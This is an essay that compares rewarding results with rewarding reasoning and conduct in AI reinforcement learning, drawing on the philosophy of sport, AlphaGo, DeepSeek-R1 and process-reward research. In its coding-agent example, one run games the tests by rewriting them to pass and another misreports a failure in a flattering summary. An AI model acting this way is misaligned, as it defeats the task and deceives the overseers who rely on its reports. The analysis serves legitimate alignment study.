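# Rewarding results or rewarding manner in the training of AI systems

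## What training can reward: results, reasoning and conduct

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its attempts at a task and making attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it to turn language models, which first learn to predict text, into systems that solve mathematics problems, write software and carry out long tasks with tools. Outcome-based evaluation scores an attempt only on what it achieved. In manner-based evaluation, the score depends on a judge's assessment of the system's reasoning or conduct, regardless of the result. Researchers disagree about which to reward. The choice matters because training reinforces whatever scores well, whether or not the score captures what the developers wanted.

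### How a score changes behaviour

A run is one complete attempt by a system at a task, from the prompt to the last action or answer. A language model produces a run in small pieces of text called tokens. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. The reward is the number that the run receives in training, and the training procedure uses that number to shift the probabilities. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, gives the simplest rule:

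$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \big(R(x,y) - b(x)\big)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the run, y_t is its t-th token, and π_θ is the probabilities the model assigns with its current internal settings θ. The sum gives the direction to change those settings to make this run more probable. The bracket gives the size and sign of the change, where R is the reward and b is a baseline, roughly the reward one would expect on that prompt. The run therefore becomes more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

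The rule applies the same number to every token in a solution. If a solution of 200 tokens ends in a wrong answer, the update lowers the probability of all 200, including those in sound steps. Such errors tend to average out with enough runs, but a single reward does not show which step was responsible for the result.

Group relative policy optimization, a common training method, compares the rewards from several runs on the same prompt. The training software subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This accounts for differences in difficulty between prompts. In Bista's example, a reward of 0.6 may be excellent for a hard theorem but poor for easy arithmetic. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model, which limits how much any reward can change it.

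### Where the score comes from

A rater is a person who scores or compares runs. Raters are slow and expensive, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' verdicts and use it in their place. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to learn from comparisons, which is to train the reward model to give the preferred run of each pair a higher score. Only the difference between the two scores is meaningful. Under the standard formula, a difference of 1.8, such as between scores of 3.0 and 1.2, implies an 86% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring run. Developers can also use an AI grader, a model that does the rater's job directly, often writing a critique or working through a list of criteria before it gives a score.

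A verifier is a program or model that decides whether an answer, a proof or a step is correct. It may compare a number with the known solution, run a program against tests, or pass a proof to a proof checker. Rule-based verifiers are consistent and take little compute, but as Liu and colleagues note, they need tasks with a reference answer or a precise specification, and many tasks have neither.

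A judge of reasoning usually reads the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) caution in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that training a model that writes out its reasoning is not the same as rewarding the reasoning, since the reward may depend on the last line alone. They also caution that the text need not represent how the model reached its answer, because most of the computation happens in the network's internal activations.

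### Two formulas

The standard outcome reward, in Bista's notation, is

$$R_{\text{out}}(x,y) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the verifier accepts the final answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the standard process reward is

$$R_{\text{process}} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

where T is the number of steps in the run and r_t is the score of step t, given the prompt and the steps up to that point. Training with feedback on individual steps is called process supervision. Under an outcome reward the model receives nothing until the end of the run; under a process reward it receives something at every step.

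Both formulas have variants. A coding task may reward the share of tests passed instead of giving all or nothing. Step scores can also be combined without summing them. If every acceptable step earns a positive score, the sum grows with the number of steps, and Liu and colleagues report that models can exploit process rewards by adding correct but irrelevant steps. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) ranks finished solutions by their lowest step score, so adding steps cannot raise a solution's score, and one bad step is enough to make it low.

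### Three questions about any score

Designing a scoring method involves three choices. The first is what the scorer looks at, which can be the final answer, the effects on the world, the written reasoning or the actions. The second is whether the scorer judges the whole run at once or each step. The third is the criterion, which can be whether the thing being judged led to success or whether a judge endorses it. Researchers often present the formulas for outcome and process rewards as two sides of a single choice. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, introduces these rewards as kinds of feedback that "differ in granularity", which is true of the formulas but addresses only the second choice.

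Uesato and colleagues point out that a person who scores reasoning steps may be judging the steps themselves or deferring to the results they led to. They add that the same distinction applies to any sequence of actions, not just reasoning.

*Math-Shepherd* shows how far fineness and criterion can come apart. Wang and colleagues wanted step scores without paying people to mark steps. To score a step, they stop the solution there and have a model finish it N times. If a_j is the answer that the j-th continuation reaches and a* is the correct answer, the score is

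$$y_{s_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*)$$

that is, the share of continuations that end correctly. A stricter-sounding variant, the "hard" estimate, gives the step 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. With eight continuations, a step from which six succeed scores 0.75 on the first version and 1 on the second; a step from which only one succeeds scores 0.125 and, again, 1. The method remains in use, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the same two estimates.

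This procedure scores each step by whether the model tends to succeed in the end, without checking whether the step itself is valid. The literature still calls the resulting model a process reward model, since the feedback arrives step by step. The procedure can therefore give a high score to a false step that the model tends to recover from, and a low score to a valid step after which the model tends to make mistakes.

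In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared a reward model trained on about 860,000 solutions scored by continuations with one trained on about 264,000 solutions whose steps people had marked. They tested both on finding the first wrong step in a solution, or reporting that there was none. Performance was measured by F1, which combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions, out of 100. The model trained on human marks averaged 56.5 and the one trained on continuations 40.1. The continuation-trained model scored higher on grade-school problems, 74.0 against 68.2, but much lower on the hardest problem set, 19.8 against 44.3. The two training sets differed in more than their labels, but a third model was trained on the same 860,000 solutions with steps marked by an AI grader, and it averaged 46.5.

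The order reversed when Zhang and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of eight solutions, judged by final answer. Continuation scores did slightly better, at 65.9% against 64.9%, though a majority vote among the eight beat both. The continuation scores, which are built from success, were thus better at identifying successful solutions but worse at identifying valid reasoning, as one would expect if the two criteria are different.

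Human marks can also depend on the outcome. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators the reference solution and told them to mark the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it expressed something incorrect, or if it had to be undone to reach the correct solution. Under the second criterion, annotators judged a step by whether it could still lead to the correct result.

Outside mathematics, the main difference between criteria is often whether an action is judged before or after its result is known. In 2022 Ought, the developer of the AI research assistant Elicit, gave the example of a system that advises on business decisions. Developers could train it on business returns, so that it learns to pick actions that look good in hindsight, or they could train it to imitate actions that a well-equipped human supervisor approves before anyone knows the result. Ought treats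 these as the ends of a spectrum and describes a system in between, which follows human choices made in advance but uses predicted long-term results to decide among options that look equally good.

The table places four scoring methods by all three questions.

| Scoring method | What the scorer looks at | How finely | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check or software tests | Final answer or finished program | Whole run | Success |
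| Share of continuations that end correctly | Written reasoning | Each step | Success |
| Raters marking the validity of steps | Written reasoning | Each step | A judge's endorsement |
| A rater reading an agent's full record | Reasoning and actions | Whole run | A judge's endorsement |

Outcome-based and manner-based evaluation differ in the last column. "Process supervision" refers only to the column before it.

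### Four runs of a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. In this example, a developer gives one a program with several failing tests and tells it to make them pass. When the agent stops, a verifier runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Separately, a judge scores the agent's manner from 0 to 1, based on the full record, including the chain of thought, the commands and every edit. The agent makes four runs, with scores chosen for illustration.

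In run A, the agent traces the failure to a bug in the program and fixes it. In run B, it rewrites the tests so that they accept the faulty output. In run C, it diagnoses the bug correctly and writes the right fix, but the tests still fail because of an unrelated problem, such as a database server being down. In run D, it guesses at which lines to change, and the tests fail.

| Run | Outcome | Manner, from the full record | Manner, from a flattering summary |
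|---|---|---|---|
| A: fixes the bug | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B: alters the tests | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| C: sound work, unrelated fault | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| D: guesses and fails | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

After standardising within the group of four, rewarding outcome alone gives +1 to A and B and −1 to C and D, while rewarding manner alone gives +1 to A and C and −1 to B and D. Both methods make runs like A more likely and runs like D less likely. Rewarding outcome also makes runs like B more likely and runs like C less likely, and rewarding manner does the reverse.

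Run B is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. A judge cannot catch it just from the fact that test files changed, because honest repairs often change them too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance problems fixed by coding agents, found that the agents had changed at least one test file in 37% of 1,259 fixes. More than half of those fixes added new test cases without modifying old ones, and only three removed any. Someone has to read the altered tests and see what they now check to tell B from A.

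Runs C and D pose the opposite difficulty, since the verifier receives the same failing tests from both. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) analyzes a similar case, in which models must either prove a statement or show that no proof exists. The checker cannot tell a failed proof of a provable statement from a bluff about an unprovable one, so it has to give both the same reward. Rewarding them differently would require information about whether the statement is provable, which the checker lacks. For C and D, the missing information is in the record of the work.

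Suppose the judge of manner sees only the agent's own summary. If all four summaries are candid, the ranking by manner stays the same. But the agent may write in run B that it corrected outdated tests, and in run D that it made a careful repair that failed because of an outside fault. The judge then has four accounts of competent work and no reason to rank one above another, as the last column of the table shows. With four equal scores, the standardised rewards are all zero and training on the group changes nothing. A judge who is swayed by reported success will place A and B above C and D, which is the ranking by outcome again. The effect is worse if the group contains two versions of run B, one with a candid summary and one with a flattering summary, because the flattering version scores higher and training makes misleading summaries more likely.

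Researchers and developers can respond to runs like these in four ways. They can reward success, which is often what they can check most reliably, and work on verifiers that B could not fool. They can reward the reasoning and conduct in A and C, on Ought's argument that a system has no reason to game a measure of results if its reward does not depend on one. They can reward success but withhold or subtract reward when a run breaks a rule of conduct. Bista does much the same by scoring a network controller on quality of service minus penalties for broken constraints and unsafe actions. Finally, they can keep the chain of thought, the model's written reasoning, out of the reward even if they score answers and actions. The aim is to protect the reasoning's monitorability, which is how well a reader can tell from it what the model is doing and why.

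## Purposive and aesthetic sports

Sport has long rewarded both results and manner. Goals decide a football match, while judges' marks for the performance decide a figure skating competition. The philosopher David Best drew this distinction in a 1974 article and developed it in his book *Philosophy and Human Movement* (1978). He called sports like football purposive and sports like figure skating aesthetic. His main question was whether a sport could be a form of art, and he concluded that it could not. He also produced an exact test for whether a result can be separated from the way someone reaches it.

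### Best's test

The test is whether one can state the aim of a sport without saying how competitors must achieve it. In football one can, since the aim is to get the ball across the line between the posts. Culbertson and McFee (2017), in *The Best Way to Locate a Purpose in Sport*, defend Best's distinction and compare a goal from a scramble in front of the net with one from an elegant volley, a shot struck before the ball touches the ground. Each counts as one goal. Best wrote that it makes perfectly good sense to urge a football team to score without caring how.

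The same advice would make no sense to a figure skater. In a double salchow, the skater takes off from the back inside edge of one skate, turns twice in the air and lands on the back outside edge of the other. Explaining what the skater has to achieve therefore means explaining how the skater has to move. Someone who crossed the same stretch of ice in another way would have done something other than a double salchow. Best wrote of aesthetic sports that "their purpose cannot be considered apart from the manner of achieving it". He noticed that some ordinary words also specify the manner of an action. Vaulting over a box means getting over it in a particular way, and some ways of dropping into water would not count as even a bad dive.

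Ryall (2018) applies the distinction to the pommel horse in *Good Games as Athletic Beauty*. Gymnasts earn marks for how they get into a handstand and how well they hold it, so reaching the position is not enough.

Running is purposive, although spectators often admire a runner's style. In the 800 metres final at the 1984 Olympics, Sebastian Coe, famous for his beautiful running, finished second to Joaquim Cruz, whose style many people thought ugly. As Culbertson and McFee point out, nobody suggested that Coe should get the gold medal for running much more beautifully and almost as fast. Mumford (2013), in *Ways of Watching Sport*, gives a similar example from the high jump. Dick Fosbury's new technique was so ungraceful that people called it a flop, but it worked, and soon all the contestants were using it.

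Skaters and divers still compete to win, so even aesthetic sports have an end beyond the performance. Best held that the gap between means and ends disappears completely only in art. Culbertson and McFee agree, and describe the gap as much narrower in aesthetic sports than in purposive ones. A few sports, such as ski jumping, combine purposive and aesthetic scoring.

The distinction also does not depend on whether a sport needs human judgement. In American football, an official has to decide whether a player who caught the ball had control of it on landing. In dinghy racing, umpires used to judge whether one boat was "mast abeam" of another, a relative position that affected how the boats could manoeuvre near each other. Culbertson and McFee use both examples to show that officials in purposive sports need a trained eye and a good view. But these officials only establish what happened, while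 a skating judge also has to mark how well the skater did it. Better cameras might reduce mistakes in all these sports without changing what earns points.

### Games and performances

Bernard Suits separated ends from means differently in his definition of games. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he proposed four elements that every game has, disagreeing with Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had argued that no single feature is common to all games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) sets out the four elements.

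Suits defined a game by four elements. The first is a goal that can be described before the game exists, which he called the prelusory goal, from the Latin word for game. In golf, this goal is to get a ball into a hole, which anyone can do without playing golf. Winning is a separate goal that players can achieve only within the game. The second element is the means that players may use, which are always less efficient than others they could have used. Golfers may not drop the ball into the hole by hand, and marathon runners may not ride bicycles. The third is the set of rules that forbids the more efficient means. The fourth is an attitude, in which players accept these rules because the game would be impossible without them. Suits also defined playing a game more briefly as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Mumford illustrates this with the shot put, since anyone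 who only wanted the shot at the far end of the field could carry it there or build a catapult.

In *The Elements of Sport* (1973), Suits held that sports have essentially the same elements as games. By 1988 he had changed his mind about some of them, arguing that figure skating, diving and gymnastics are performances, not games. Games have referees, he wrote, whereas these sports have judges, who assess qualities such as the elegance of a dive. On this view, an Olympic skater is competing but not playing a game, like a pianist in a piano competition. *On Judged Sports* (Hurka, 2015) recounts the debate that followed this change of view.

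Klaus Meier replied in the same year that judged sports do have rules of the kind Suits had described. A diver may not use a higher tower than the other competitors. Hurka adds that a diver may not wear a jet pack to gain height or carry lead weights to enter the water vertically. He also points out that skaters make strategic choices, much as golfers do. At the 1988 Winter Olympics, Brian Orser led before the last part of the men's event and had planned two triple axels, a difficult jump. He replaced the second with an easier double, expecting that to be enough, and won silver.

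Suits answered Meier in 1989 by asking what the prelusory goal of diving could be. He ruled out getting fully under water, because that is inevitable once the dive has begun, and quickly rejected vertical entry too. That left the whole dive, but then diving would be the only game in which judges score the goal itself. In chess, for example, players admire the skill with which someone reaches checkmate, but nobody scores the checkmate.

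### Beauty in the goal or in the rules

In 1989, Scott Kretchmar proposed that the goal of diving is to get under water, a goal Suits had dismissed, and that the demand for beauty is one of the obstacles. In Kretchmar's story, as Hurka reports it, a boy escapes from bears by jumping off a cliff into a river. Once this becomes easy and boring, the boy adds a somersault, then twists and more somersaults. When he has mastered those, his father suggests that he try to make the dives beautiful, which keeps him challenged for years.

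Hurka puts beauty in the goal instead. He suggests that divers set out to dive beautifully and then accept rules that make this harder. A simple swan dive can easily look graceful, but it is much harder to look graceful while tumbling and twisting and still enter the water vertically. Hurka sees nothing odd in scoring beauty, since people commonly rank paintings, poems and musical performances by it. He also finds support in the traditional marks for figure skating, where technical merit measures the obstacles a skater overcame and artistic impression measures success in reaching the goal.

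If beauty is an obstacle in diving, a beautiful dive is valuable mainly because it is hard to do, and artistic impression is one more aspect of technical merit, whereas if beauty is the goal, it has value apart from the dive's difficulty. Hurka thinks the second view matches the attitudes of skaters and spectators, some of whom enjoy the medallists' exhibition afterwards about as much as the contest. He also argues that skaters cared about beauty from the start and that the harder jumps came later. This historical argument is weaker than his appeal to Suits's definition of a game, because he gives no records to support it and Kretchmar did not offer his story as history. Under Suits's definition, the rules of a game are supposed to make its goal harder to reach, but rules about somersaults don't make it harder for a diver to get into the water.

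Suits requires a goal that one can state before the rules, whereas Best asks whether one can state the goal apart from the manner of reaching it. A beautiful dive meets Suits's requirement, because someone could want to dive beautifully before anyone had written rules for diving. But it fails Best's test, because nobody can say what makes a dive beautiful without describing how the diver moves. Hurka can therefore count diving as a game and Best can count it as an aesthetic sport without contradicting each other.

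Kretchmar's goal of getting under water easily passes Best's test, but that does not show that competitive diving is purposive. Every diver gets under water, and the marks that separate the winner from the rest depend on manner. Best's test shows what a competition rewards only if we apply it to what the score measures, which may not be the goal that someone names for the activity.

### Scoring rules and athletes' intentions

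In his book *Watching Sport*, Mumford objected to what he took to be Best's argument that athletes aim to win and produce beauty only as a by-product, while artists aim at beauty. Mumford replied that artists, too, usually aim at something more specific than beauty. A painter may want to experiment with contrasting colours or convey the loneliness of human life, and beauty may emerge from the attempt. He concluded that sport and art are alike in this respect.

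Mumford, in *The aesthetics of sport and the arts*, considers whether sports such as gymnastics and ice dance are an exception, since their competitors try to produce something with aesthetic value. He argues that they do so in order to win. If officials prohibited a move that skaters and judges had considered beautiful, almost every serious competitor would stop using it, and anyone who kept using it would have given up competing in order to make something beautiful. He concludes that winning is the primary aim in every sport.

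Culbertson and McFee answer that by "purpose" Best meant the purpose of the activity, not anyone's state of mind. People take on that purpose by playing, whatever else they have in mind. A goalkeeper who starts juggling the ball seems to have stopped playing football, until someone explains that he is protecting a lead by using up time. The explanation connects the juggling to the purpose of the game, without anyone having to ask about his motives. Athletes also cannot change what counts as success by intending something different. On their reading, Best's distinction concerns what determines winning and losing under each sport's scoring rules.

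Mumford's own example supports this answer, because the difference that Best described remains even if the footballer wants to win just as much as the skater. The skater drops the prohibited move because the code determines which movements earn marks, while the footballer needs no such list, because any permitted way of getting the ball into the net counts equally as a goal.

Mumford claims that competition tends to produce beauty even when nobody aims at it. He compares an untrained runner flailing with tiredness to a trained athlete trying to beat everyone else. The athlete is usually better to watch, because much of what makes people faster, such as control and an efficient stride, also looks good. Scoring only the result may therefore improve the manner as well. Mumford allows for exceptions, and Ryall gives one in Emil Zátopek, a great distance runner who bobbed, staggered and clutched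 at his torso as he ran.

### What judges of manner reward

Culbertson and McFee argue that judges in aesthetic sports, despite the name, mostly reward athletes for meeting specifications rather than for beauty. The rules of figure skating specify the jumps, spins and footwork, and judges award points for performing them as specified. The movements need not be graceful, and skaters have little freedom to make them so. Culbertson and McFee also complain that the skating boot spoils the line of the leg by forcing a right angle at the ankle.

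Ryall makes the same point about gymnastics. A gymnast who used the vault as a prop in a beautiful dance would score nothing, because the dance would not meet the rules of vaulting. Those rules specify deductions for particular faults in take-off and landing, and for starting before an official raises the flag. In diving, each dive has a set value based on its difficulty, and judges deduct points for departures from a perfect version, so a performance that the crowd loves can still lose.

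Such detailed rules give judges a public standard for which features of the manner earn points, though judges may still apply it inaccurately or with bias. Aesthetic sports remain aesthetic rather than purposive under these rules, because the specification of a salchow describes how to move, and the judge still marks how well the skater did it.

This complicates Hurka's account. Skaters and spectators may want beauty, but the marks do not necessarily measure it. Ryall suggests that sports value certain movements because skill and beauty tend to go together, and that the rules may have begun as aesthetic judgements. Once the rules exist, however, they determine the score. Mumford's skaters would drop a prohibited move even if they and everyone watching still found it beautiful. A written standard for manner can thus lead competitors away from the quality it was meant to reward.

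### Fouls and admiration

Means matter in purposive sports. On Suits's account, a game cannot exist without rules against the more efficient means. Football has a rule against handling the ball, which Diego Maradona broke when he scored with his hand against England at the 1986 World Cup. The goal should not have counted. Culbertson and McFee stress that the referee allowed it because he was mistaken about what had happened, not because he valued the wrong style of play.

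A rule against fouls forbids some ways of scoring but treats all the permitted ones equally. In football, a legal goal from a scramble counts as much as one from a volley. A skating judge, by contrast, gives some performances higher marks than others even when they all follow the rules. An organiser can therefore restrict how competitors score without having anyone grade how well they do it.

Admiring how a goal was scored is also different from counting it toward the result. Culbertson and McFee give the example of television's Goal of the Month, in which a panel and the audience pick the best goals. Every entry has already counted as a goal, it need not have won its match, and the panel's choice changes no result. They add that people who admire elegance in purposive sports do not usually ask for a change in the scoring, such as extra points for an elegant try in rugby. The admiration often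 depends on success. If an elegant pass doesn't reach a teammate, spectators can at best applaud the attempt.

Hurka mentions Brazilian national sides that have preferred attacking football for aesthetic reasons, even though defensive play might have given them a better chance of winning. The scoring rules do not reward this choice. People can thus agree that one way of playing is better to watch, or even better to adopt, without agreeing that it should earn more points. Awarding more points would need a separate argument about what the competition is for.

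### Three training tasks

Best wrote about sport, and the application of his test to AI training is this reference's own. Passing a hidden test suite, a set of software tests that the model cannot see, is a purposive task. A developer can state the goal, that every test passes, without saying how the program should work or how the model should write it. A ban on altering the tests is like a rule against fouls. Proving a theorem is also purposive, although the validity of each step is part of the goal, so a true conclusion at the end of a faulty argument does not meet it. Any valid proof will do, however clumsy, and the goal does not specify how the model should search for one or what it should write in its chain of thought. Writing to a bereaved person is on the aesthetic side. It would make no sense to tell a model that the wording does not matter as long as the letter offers condolence,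 because offering condolence consists largely in choosing words with tact and attention to the person's loss. A developer could substitute a separate goal, such as a high rating from the recipient, but that would be a different task, and a model might achieve it with flattery or invented memories. The manner that belongs to the goal is that of the letter itself, and Best's test does not settle whether training should also reward the reasoning that produced it.

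## The case for rewarding results

Go is a purposive game in Best's sense. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, regardless of style. Supporters of outcome-based evaluation want training to work this way wherever the task allows. A program can often check a result easily, and the check doesn't depend on a judge's taste. Supporters also expect a system rewarded only for results to find good methods that judges would have marked down, and their favourite example comes from Go.

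### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its developers had trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, and had then made it play against versions of itself, with a reward that depended only on who won.

On the 37th move of its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo put a black stone in a largely open area on the right side of the board, on the fifth line from the edge. Players usually contest territory on the third and fourth lines, and a stone on the fifth seemed to leave Lee too much ground beneath it. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank commentating in English, called the move very surprising. According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an account by someone watching, he took it for a transmission error. His fellow commentator Chris Garlock,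 managing editor of the American Go E-Journal, said he had thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo the year before, said it was "not a human move" and kept repeating how beautiful it was. The technology site Gigaom put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000.

When Lee returned to the board, he studied the move for a while. He resigned after 211 moves and later called the move "creative and beautiful". AlphaGo won the match four games to one.

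A judge who scored each move against expert practice would probably have given this one a low mark, and training on such marks would have made similar moves rarer. Rewarding wins did not have that effect. How much the move contributed to the win is less clear. Gigaom wrote that the move lost Lee the game, but a researcher on the AlphaGo team told the University of Toronto that it is generally hard to tell which moves in Go are decisive. A move's rarity also does not make it good or bad. According to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), Lee won the fourth game after playing a move that AlphaGo had also given a 1-in-10,000 chance of being played.

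The experts' first verdict on move 37 was wrong, but some revised it after a closer look. The example is therefore strongest as evidence against relying on judges who must grade many outputs quickly, as raters and AI graders usually do in training.

### A reasoning model trained on answers

The best-known test of outcome rewards on language models came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without first being shown worked examples of reasoning. Rule-based verifiers checked its final answers to mathematics problems and tested the programs it wrote. The only other reward was for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. The researchers placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model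 could discover.

For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions, and the training software scored each one relative to the group's average. Over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, the software scored more than five million solutions, some tens of thousands of tokens long. People could not have marked the steps in all these solutions by hand. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, although nobody had rewarded it for this.

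These habits are only a loose parallel to move 37, because most judges would approve of checking one's work, and Guo and colleagues note that the underlying model had already read a large amount of mathematical text and code containing reasoning. The model's tendency to mix English and Chinese within one chain of thought is a closer parallel, because readers disliked it. When Guo and colleagues trained the later R1 model, they added a reward for manner, which favoured keeping to one language. They report that this made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

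Outcome rewards also work only if the model sometimes succeeds. If all 16 solutions to a problem fail, the model learns nothing from them. DeepSeek's early attempts with two smaller models produced no meaningful improvement on the same competition, which the company attributed to the models' limited capacity.

### Why DeepSeek turned away from judging steps

Guo and colleagues also tried process reward models, which score individual steps, and list three reasons for giving them up. First, a step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether a step is correct, since automatic marking may be unreliable and human marking is too slow to scale up. Third, using a trained model to judge steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining that model in response takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

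Long chains of thought make the first two problems worse. Suppose a model tries a substitution, finds that it leads nowhere, and goes back. The substitution didn't contribute to the answer, but trying it may have been sensible. Marking it as an error discourages exploration, while marking it as correct rewards dead ends. Rewarding only the final answer removes the need to grade the step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, claims that R1's ability to correct itself would not have emerged if training had rewarded individual steps.

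The third reason applies to all learned judges, including those that don't score individual steps. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek avoided all neural reward models, even those that score only the outcome. For general requests, where it had no rule to apply, it used a learned preference model, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in the final stage, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek's experience therefore supports fixed rules over learned judges more strongly than it supports whole-run scores over step scores.

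The account of the failed attempts is brief and gives no figures. The authors say that step-level reward models were good at picking the best of several finished answers, and that their failure does not prove the approach unworkable. The next section covers head-to-head experiments on process supervision, which are a stronger test.

### Learning about steps from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes does not require far more data than learning from step-by-step rewards. Many researchers had assumed that it must, because a single score does not show which step deserved the credit. The paper considers a fixed collection of recorded runs, each with H steps. Every step has a true reward, and the outcome is the sum of these rewards. A learner with process supervision receives each step's reward,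 while one with outcome supervision receives only the total.

Their method turns totals into step scores. The learner searches a set of candidate scoring functions for the one whose step scores add up most closely to the recorded totals. It then fills in the missing step rewards with these estimates and applies any algorithm designed for step-by-step feedback. If the set of candidates contains the true scoring function, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error is bounded as follows:

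$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here π is a policy, meaning a way of choosing actions, and J(π) is its actual average total reward. The other term on the left is the average predicted from the estimated step scores. On the right, n is the number of recorded runs, |R| is the number of candidate scoring functions, and C measures how well the recorded runs cover what the policy would do. The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The number of runs that guarantees a given accuracy grows with H³, so doubling the number of steps multiplies it by eight if nothing else changes. This growth is substantial but far slower than exponential, and this is the sense in which outcome supervision is no harder "up to polynomial factors".

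The result depends on the coverage assumption, that C is not too large:

$$C=\max_{h,\,s,\,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s_h,a_h)}{d^{\text{data}}(s_h,a_h)}$$

The numerator is how often the new policy reaches situation s at step h and takes action a there, and the denominator is how often this happens in the recorded runs. If it happens in 10% of the new policy's runs but only 1% of the recorded runs, the ratio is 10. If it never happens in the recorded runs, there is no guarantee.

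Jia and colleagues show that it is enough for the data to cover individual actions. Earlier analyses had often required it to cover whole runs, which is much more demanding. For example, suppose a task has 20 steps with two possible actions at each, and the step number is all that matters about the situation. If the recorded runs choose at random and the new policy always takes the better action, each of its actions appears in half of the records, so C is 2. But its full sequence of 20 actions appears in only about one record in a million.

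The main difficulty in the proof is that errors can cancel. The estimated scores might be too high at one step and too low at a later one, so the total looks right. The estimate would then be badly wrong for a new policy that takes only one of those steps. The proof assumes that the current situation contains everything that affects what happens next, so runs that reach the same situation by different routes can continue in the same ways. Suppose the estimate is 0.3 too high on one route into a situation and 0.3 too low on another. A later error of −0.3 cancels the first error but brings the second to −0.6, so the mismatch shows up in the totals. If the totals fit well, the accumulated error must therefore be nearly the same for every common route into a frequently visited situation, and likewise for the routes out of it. Situations where this fails must be rare in the data, and good coverage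 makes them rare under the new policy too.

Jia and colleagues also look at a shortcut for developers who can rerun a task from any point. *Math-Shepherd* scores a step by how often continuations from it succeed. Jia and colleagues prove that using such success rates as step rewards can lead to a policy at least a third of a point worse than the best, on tasks where the total runs from 0 to 1. Adding up success rates gives credit repeatedly for being in a promising position. The remedy is to score each step by how much it changed the expected result. The average total of these changes equals the new policy's gain over the one that produced the continuations, so maximising that average also maximises the gain.

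### Limits of the theorem

The guarantee covers fixed collections of past runs, whereas R1-Zero learned from new runs that it generated. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extended the analysis to learners that gather their own data. With good coverage, outcome feedback again came close to step feedback. But they also constructed tasks with only two steps, where the reward depends on d features. Learning these tasks from step feedback takes a number of runs that grows roughly with d², while learning them from outcome feedback takes a number that grows exponentially in d.

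Language models also fit the coverage assumption poorly. When a model writes token by token, its situation is the whole text so far, so two runs that diverge never reach the same situation again. The argument about shared situations therefore does not apply. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this setting covering individual actions essentially amounts to covering whole runs. The coverage requirement can then become impractically large for step feedback as well as outcome feedback. The theorem removes a general reason to expect outcome rewards to fail, but it does not explain why they worked for R1-Zero.

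For safety, the theorem's most important limit is that its step rewards are parts of the same total that the outcome measures. It compares coarse and fine measurements of one quantity, so both learners aim for the same behaviour. In the coding agent example, if altering the tests earns full reward, a learner that masters either kind of feedback will alter them. A judge who marks down run B for altering the tests is applying a different criterion, which the theorem does not cover. The estimated step scores don't fill this gap. They can predict totals well even when individual scores are wrong, so they may not identify which steps were sound.

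### Luck

Critics object that a result is partly luck. A careless decision can turn out well and a careful one badly, and people are poor at allowing for this. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a physician decides to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. The man survives in one version and dies in another. Participants tended to rate the physician's thinking as better when the operation succeeded, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Participants who were asked whether the outcome should affect their ratings agreed that it should not.

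Supporters of outcome rewards can reply that training compares ways of acting over many runs, where luck tends to average out, so it doesn't need to judge any single decision. Suppose a careful method succeeds 70% of the time and a careless one 50%. If a developer tries each once, there is a 15% chance that the careless method succeeds and the careful one fails. If the developer tries each 100 times, the chance that the careless method succeeds more often is less than 1%. The physician in Baron and Hershey's case made one decision, but a hospital that tracked a thousand such operations could learn a good deal from the results.

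Outcome bias is also a problem for manner-based evaluation, because a rater swayed by success is partly scoring the outcome. Hiding the result from the rater avoids this but also withholds useful evidence.

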